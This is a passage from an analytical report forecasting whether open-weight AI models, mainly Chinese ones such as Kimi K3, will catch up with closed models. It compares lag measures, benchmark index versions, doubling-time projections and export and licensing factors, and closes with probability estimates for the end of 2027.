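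### Practice tasks, customers and staff

Developers now train models on large numbers of practice tasks that software can score, such as fixing a program or finding information. Each task needs a realistic setting and a reliable check. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot trained K3 in 51 million temporary virtual computers, so open-weight developers can work at this scale. Interconnects reports that Anthropic's data budget is in the billions of dollars, while China's data industry is only emerging. Developers trying to catch up can buy or build tasks that resemble public tests, but they know less about the private tasks that closed developers use.

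Paying customers give closed developers another advantage. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025. The revenue pays for chips, and customers' complaints show developers which failures matter in real work. The analysts preferred Fable 5 for daily work even though K3 scored higher on their own tests, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around Fable.

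The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which free open-weight models attract users, whose improvements make the models more attractive. By March, people had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. But when customers run a model on their own machines, its developer doesn't see what they ask or where it fails.

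Closed developers also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that the US salaries are worth about twice as much after adjusting for living costs. Moonshot has still built a very strong team, so pay is probably a smaller cause of the gap than chips.

### The decision to publish weights

The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on which companies release the weights of their best models. Meta was the main American supplier of open weights until April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark, its first fully closed model. One reason Meta gave was that other laboratories had used Llama's architecture without authorisation, according to City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026).

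How much Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark's weights affected the gap depends on which of Epoch AI's score tables is used. In the May table, the best open-weight model on the day Muse Spark came out was GLM-5.1, with a lag of 244 days. Muse Spark scored five points higher, so publishing its weights that day would have cut the lag to one or two months. Muse Spark's score is lower in the August table, where publication would have reduced only the score gap, from 7.7 points to 6.0, and left the lag unchanged.

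Companies switch between open and closed releases. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and later released gpt-oss with open weights. Baidu had favoured closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success. Meta moved to closed models in April but apparently planned to offer open versions of its new generation eventually, according to Epoch AI.

A company can also publish weights but restrict their use. @IT (2026) reports that Moonshot set stricter terms for K3 than for K2. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 under the permissive Apache licence, but limited commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Such terms don't change a model's test scores, so the measured lag stays the same even if some companies can't use the model as they want.

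Open weights make commercial sense for companies that earn money from something else. Nvidia sells chips to people who run its models, IBM sells consulting and software, and Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud service. Start-ups such as Moonshot have no such business to support them. According to Interconnects, Chinese laboratories first published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Publishing also lets other companies serve the model on their own chips, which helps a developer that is short of chips.

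Moonshot may have tightened its licence to earn more from that arrangement, since large hosting companies now need a separate agreement. If licence fees and subscriptions don't cover the cost of training, the company will have a stronger reason to keep its best models closed. China's government could make a move to closed models less likely. It supports several of the developers through an $8 billion state fund and other means, and in July President Xi Jinping publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source.

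### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Less than a week after Moonshot released K3, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions over alleged distillation. Officials had considered milder measures in 2025, including a rule that companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restricting open models. Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of that week. FuneralAI, a Chinese blog, later put the number at more than 270 and noted that the government had not banned K3. It argues that openness gave Moonshot some protection, because far fewer companies would have defended a closed Chinese model.

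A ban would have no immediate effect on the measured lag, because K3 would be just as capable. It would reduce Moonshot's income and the feedback it gets from American users, which could slow its work on later models. Chinese limits on exporting AI technology, which Beijing was considering in July, could affect the lag sooner if they stopped developers from publishing new weights.

### How soon each cause takes effect

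| Cause | Likely direction now | When it can change the lag |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes or withholds weights | Either | The same day |
| Defences against distillation | Wider | Within months, through models now in training |
| Limits on renting chips | Wider | Mostly from early 2027, when existing services need licences |
| Copying a new method | Narrower | A few months to a year after the method appears |
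| New American data centres | Wider | Over one to three years |
| Better Chinese chips | Narrower | Over several years |

The effects of the distillation defences and the rental limits will be hard to tell apart, because both affect the same companies at almost the same time. If GLM-5.5 comes out late and disappoints, either could be responsible. If Google and Meta also make their models harder to distil and Chinese progress slows before the February licence deadline, distillation was probably important.

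Epoch AI expects export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production to keep Chinese developers from narrowing the gap much over the next two or three years. It is less certain about later years, when China may produce enough good chips of its own. Closed developers may also gain an advantage by running more copies of better models in their own research. In April, Epoch AI thought this advantage was noticeable at most, but expected it to grow within a few years. The gap could then widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

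## Projecting whether open-weight models will catch up

Open-weight models have already caught up with closed ones by some definitions and are months behind by others. Anyone forecasting whether they will catch up therefore needs to choose a test, an index and a date. In early December 2026, four possible tests gave different answers:

| Test | Result by 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Equal score on a general index | No, 337 against 368 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index |
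| Lag below 90 days on that index | Yes from 4 to 29 November, no since then |
| First place for a day on any well-known ranking | Yes, on Arena's web-coding ranking in July |
| Lead held for three months on a general index | No |

### What counts as catching up

Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding ranking within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That ranking covers code for websites and user interfaces, and K3 led in six of its seven categories, according to Mozilla. But on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional office work, K3 was 92 Elo rating points behind Claude Fable 5, which means Fable 5 would be expected to win about 63% of direct comparisons between the two.

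K3 also scored higher than Fable 5 on the benchmark set Cloutier and colleagues published in August. A forecasting question would have resolved to yes that month if it accepted any published average, but not if it specified the Artificial Analysis index.

Whether an open-weight model has "zero lag" depends on how lag is measured. Suppose one had come out on 3 December with a score of 368, the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Under Raschka's rule, its lag would be 24 days, because Fable 5.2 reached that score on 9 November. Epoch AI's rule counts from the last day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, which would be 3 December, so the lag would be zero.

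A clearer question would be whether, on 31 December 2027, a model whose weights the public can download will score higher on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index than every closed model in general release. The resolution criteria should name a substitute in case Artificial Analysis stops publishing that index.

### How the lag moves between releases

The lag drops as soon as a better open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one does. On Raschka's index, K3's lag had reached 194 days when the release of K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November cut the lag to 64 days.

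If the lag on release day is r days and a better open-weight model comes out every i days, then:

Average lag ≈ r + i/2

For K3, this gives 95 + 100/2, or 145 days. If K3.1 Pro stays the best open-weight model for 88 days, its average lag will be 108 days. A developer can therefore lower the average lag by releasing models more often, even if each one is just as far behind on its first day.

By the same arithmetic, K3.1 Pro's lag will be 121 days on 31 December unless a stronger open-weight model comes out first. Past intervals between Kimi launches suggest another around 19 January, with the weights perhaps 11 days later, by which time the lag would be 151 days. If the new model equals Fable 5.2, the lag would then fall to 82 days. The gap would have almost halved overnight but would still be wider than on 4 November, so a forecaster looking for a trend should compare release days with release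 days, or averages with averages.

Measurements on single benchmarks can also overstate how far behind a new model is. One data point in *How far behind are open models?* puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind because it passed a threshold that closed models had passed ten months earlier, although the model as a whole was closer to the frontier. The method assigns that whole gap to K2.5's release date, so a trend line of the gap can rise in the month when open-weight models catch up on an old test.

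### Dborin's forecast for 3 December

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, looked at how long open-weight models had taken to reach closed models' scores on the main Artificial Analysis index. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) found that this lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024. Extending a straight line through the data put the lag at zero around 3 December 2026.

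Dborin explained why the trend line might be wrong. The same calculation on 18 separate benchmarks showed open-weight models lagging by an average of just under five months, with an almost flat trend. The lag in coding had dropped from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. Dborin wrote that one could predict either parity by Christmas or a steady five-month lag that might even be growing, depending on the measure.

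On 3 December the lag on the Progress Index was 93 days, or 3.1 months. The falling line's projection was off by that amount, and the flat line's by a little under two months. On the ECI, the lag was probably at least 142 days, or 4.7 months, very close to the flat line. Neither index reproduces Dborin's calculation exactly, but the falling line was less accurate on both.

The falling line's prediction had looked much more accurate in July. K3 scored 57 on version 4.1 of the main index, and the first closed model to reach that score was Fable 5, launched on 9 June. By that measure, K3 was 48 days behind when its weights came out, about half its lag on the Progress Index.

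One likely reason for the failure is that the steepest part of the fall, at the start, comes from the weakest data, since today's hard tests can't reliably rank models from 2024.

The exact date was also much less certain than it looked. On version 4.1, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A line through just these two points falls by 0.36 months each month and reaches zero in late March 2027, almost four months after Dborin's date. If the line continued, open-weight models would lead by more than three months at the end of 2027. But a straight line doesn't account for copying and distillation becoming less useful as the lag approaches zero, since both need a better model to learn from.

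An earlier fall in the gap also did not last. By Mozilla's estimate, closed models' average lead on leading benchmarks fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 that August, according to Business Standard. Extending that trend would have predicted parity within about two weeks. The lead came close to zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, but later grew to 3.3 points.

### Scores from different index versions

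Artificial Analysis changed its main index several times between Dborin's forecast and December. The published scores give this history:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Before 4.1 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| 17 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 (weights due 27 July) | 3 |
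| 1 September | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | Kimi K3, 60 | 6 |
| Mid-September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 53 | Kimi K3, 44 | 9 |
| November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 19 |

The gap in the last column grows sixfold in four months, but only part of that growth is real. In Mozilla's September figures, K3 was three points behind the best closed model. On the day Mozilla's data ended, Fable 5.1 raised the top score from 63 to 66 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), widening the gap to six points. The next increase, from six points to nine, came from new tests, since K3 and Fable 5.1 had not changed.

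The switch to version 4.1 had a similar effect. In April, K2.6 was six points behind GPT-5.5 in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, K2.6 scored 43 and GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the new version, doubling the gap to 12 points.

In both of these cases, the new version of the test widened the gap between open-weight and closed models, so a forecast question should name the version. There are still good reasons to replace tests that models have nearly mastered. The blogger datamager recommends replacing any test that models will probably master within six months and always keeping at least three that are too hard for today's best models.

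### A projection from doubling times

A different projection uses Mozilla's September figures, which are based on METR's time horizons. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continue, open-weight models will eventually catch up.

Closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, so it grows by 4.4/5.5, or 0.8, doublings during the 4.4 months by which open-weight models lag. Closed models' time horizon is therefore 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as long as that of open-weight models. If closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, open-weight models can handle tasks of about seven hours.

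Open-weight models have a doubling time of 3.9 months, or 0.256 doublings a month, and closed models have one of 5.5 months, or 0.182 doublings a month. At these rates, the gap shrinks by 0.075 doublings a month and closes in about 11 months. Open-weight models would therefore catch up in late July 2027, counting from the end of Mozilla's data on 1 September 2026.

The same calculation in one step is:

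Months until they meet = lag × open doubling time / (closed doubling time − open doubling time)

| Open-weight doubling time | Closed doubling time | Months until they meet |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 months | 5.5 months | 11 |
| 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 20 |
| 5.0 months | 5.5 months | 44 |
| 3.9 months | 4.5 months | 29 |
| 3.9 months | 3.6 months | Never |

The last row uses METR's November 2026 estimate that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, closed models would gain 0.278 doublings a month, and a lag of 4.4 months for open-weight models in September 2026 would grow to 5.6 months by the end of 2027.

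The two doubling times for closed models are based on different tasks and periods. Mozilla calls its fit a "simplified reproduction" and uses METR's older set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, on which Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's November estimate covers more recent progress by leading models and uses newer, harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. Combining the 12-hour and 27-hour figures into one series gives a doubling time of about eight months, longer than either published estimate, probably because the new tasks are harder.

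Combining METR's 3.6 months with Mozilla's 3.9 therefore biases the comparison against open-weight models, whose progress may also have sped up since Mozilla's fit. A sound comparison would test both groups on the same tasks over the same period. Until someone publishes one, a forecaster should treat both "11 months" and "never" as possible.

Mozilla's doubling times imply that the lag has been shrinking by 0.41 months every month. Projecting backwards at that rate gives a lag of about nine months in October 2025. That fits UK AISI's range of 6 to 10 months for cyber skills that year, but it is three times Epoch AI's general lag. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Dborin found the largest fall in coding. Mozilla's fit is therefore better evidence that open-weight models are catching up in software than in general.

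### The case for convergence

The best argument for convergence is that open-weight developers have stayed close to the frontier with far less computing power than their rivals. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes an earlier forecast, which predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. By the time the post was written, the gap appeared to be closing, and Epoch AI estimated it at about a year. It is now three to five months on public tests.

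In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) doubts that open-weight models will reach parity with closed ones, but admits that they have stayed closer than most experts expected. Lambert also thinks China is the most likely place for a breakthrough that would put open-weight models ahead. Chinese laboratories openly build on each other's methods, so a good idea can quickly improve several companies' models.

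Supporters of convergence also point to shorter catch-up times. The chief technology officer of AiEnsured told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially", from ten months to four, and would soon disappear. An exponential fall alone would not close the gap, though. Another fall by the same proportion would leave 1.6 months, and the next about three weeks.

Cloutier and colleagues' finding that catch-up times halve with each era has a similar limit, because closed developers keep releasing better models while open-weight models catch up. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and by then Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Another halving would shorten the catch-up time to about 73 days, but OpenAI and Anthropic together have averaged a new model every 51 days in the current era, so a successor would probably still arrive first. After one more halving, to about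 37 days, an open-weight model could match a new closed leader before the next closed model came out.

Open-weight models are most likely to catch up in coding. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures work on a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 58.2%, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Lambert expects open-weight models to stay close in coding because developers can train on public code and software can check the results.

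### The case for permanent catch-up

In February 2026, Lambert considered it by far the most likely outcome that open-weight models would stay six to nine months behind closed ones. Lambert argues that closed models keep making new kinds of valuable work possible, which open-weight developers then take months to match, and that leading American laboratories know better which skills matter to customers. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as models come to learn more from practice than from a teacher model's answers. To take the lead, open-weight developers would need something like a hundredfold cut in training costs or a way to combine expert models trained by different groups.

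Lambert's range was too pessimistic for public tests in December, but it fits the rough estimate for private tests much better. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argues that a single number hides which capabilities are missing. For example, in Mozilla's figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 89% on finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scores 41%. A company that works with very long documents would have gained little from open models matching closed ones at coding.

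K3 led Lambert to reconsider the likely outcomes, but he still sees a difference between benchmark performance and practical use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight developers will keep pace on established benchmarks, but notes that closed models with similar scores have tended to be more robust and useful. It also predicts that changes in distillation, such as new regulation, won't determine the balance of capabilities between open and closed models.

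In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi was more sceptical of K3, putting it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. A preliminary, unofficial ECI score placed K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Much of the improvement may have come from its size, and thezvi expected it to be a while before Moonshot could make another such jump. But with K3.1 Pro, further training at the same size cut the release-day lag from 95 days to 64, which is evidence against relying too heavily on size as the explanation.

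Thezvi also argues that a month of lag now represents more progress than it used to. If closed models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, Mozilla's figure of a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks 2.3 times as long as open-weight models can. If they double every 5.5 months, the same lag means tasks 1.74 times as long.

The record so far suggests that open-weight models will keep trailing closed ones, with occasional ties. Tunguz (2026), an investor, finds that open-weight models have repeatedly matched closed ones, from DeepSeek R1 to K3, but have never taken a material lead. Closed developers have also displaced one another at the top of the main index. Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. To lead, an open-weight model has to beat the best model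 from several well-funded companies, so a delay at one of them may not be enough to put it ahead.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

The average lag over October to December 2027 is a better forecasting target than the lag on one day, which a single release could change by months. On the Progress Index, the daily lag averaged 129 days from 27 July to 3 December 2026. A reasonable rule is that the gap has closed if the average for late 2027 is below 60 days, held if it is 60 to 180, and widened if it is above 180. If a better open-weight model comes out every 88 days, an average below 60 would require a lag of about two weeks on release day.

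The forecast depends heavily on whether Chinese developers can still train larger models despite the limits on renting chips. If Moonshot or Zhipu publishes the weights of a new, larger base model by 30 June 2027, that would be early evidence that they can. A 60% chance of such a release seems reasonable, because Zhipu's GLM-5.5 could arrive early in 2027 and Moonshot's K4 around the middle of the year.

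| Outcome at the end of 2027 | If one publishes by 30 June | If neither does | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap closes | 15% | 5% | 11% |
| Gap holds | 65% | 50% | 59% |
| Gap widens | 20% | 45% | 30% |

The overall chance of a wider gap is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 45%, or 30%. These probabilities are judgements, not results from a fitted model. Widening seems more likely than closing because the chip limits and the defences against distillation should have most of their effect in 2027, while better Chinese chips will take longer.

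If the gap is closing, then by mid-2027 new open-weight leaders should start matching closed models released less than a month earlier, and the lag on private benchmarks should shrink too. Better scores on public coding tests alone would be weak evidence that the gap is closing, because open-weight models were already close to closed ones on those tests in 2026.

If the gap is holding, each new open-weight leader should match a closed model that is two to four months old. The lag will then rise to perhaps five or six months before the next release brings it down again. A lag of 150 days in late January would therefore not be a sign of widening, since K3's lag also passed 150 days.

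The clearest early sign that the gap is widening would be a long wait for a better open-weight model. If none appears by 15 March 2027, K3.1 Pro's lag will pass K3's peak of 194 days. Other signs would be a further delay to GLM-5.5 or K4, or a decision to launch either without publishing its weights.

An open-weight model could briefly take first place even if the average gap holds. A reasonable estimate is a 20% chance that one leads the Progress Index for at least a day by the end of 2027, and about a 3% chance that one leads for three months in a row. At the current pace of releases, a model would probably have to outscore several new closed models to keep the lead that long.
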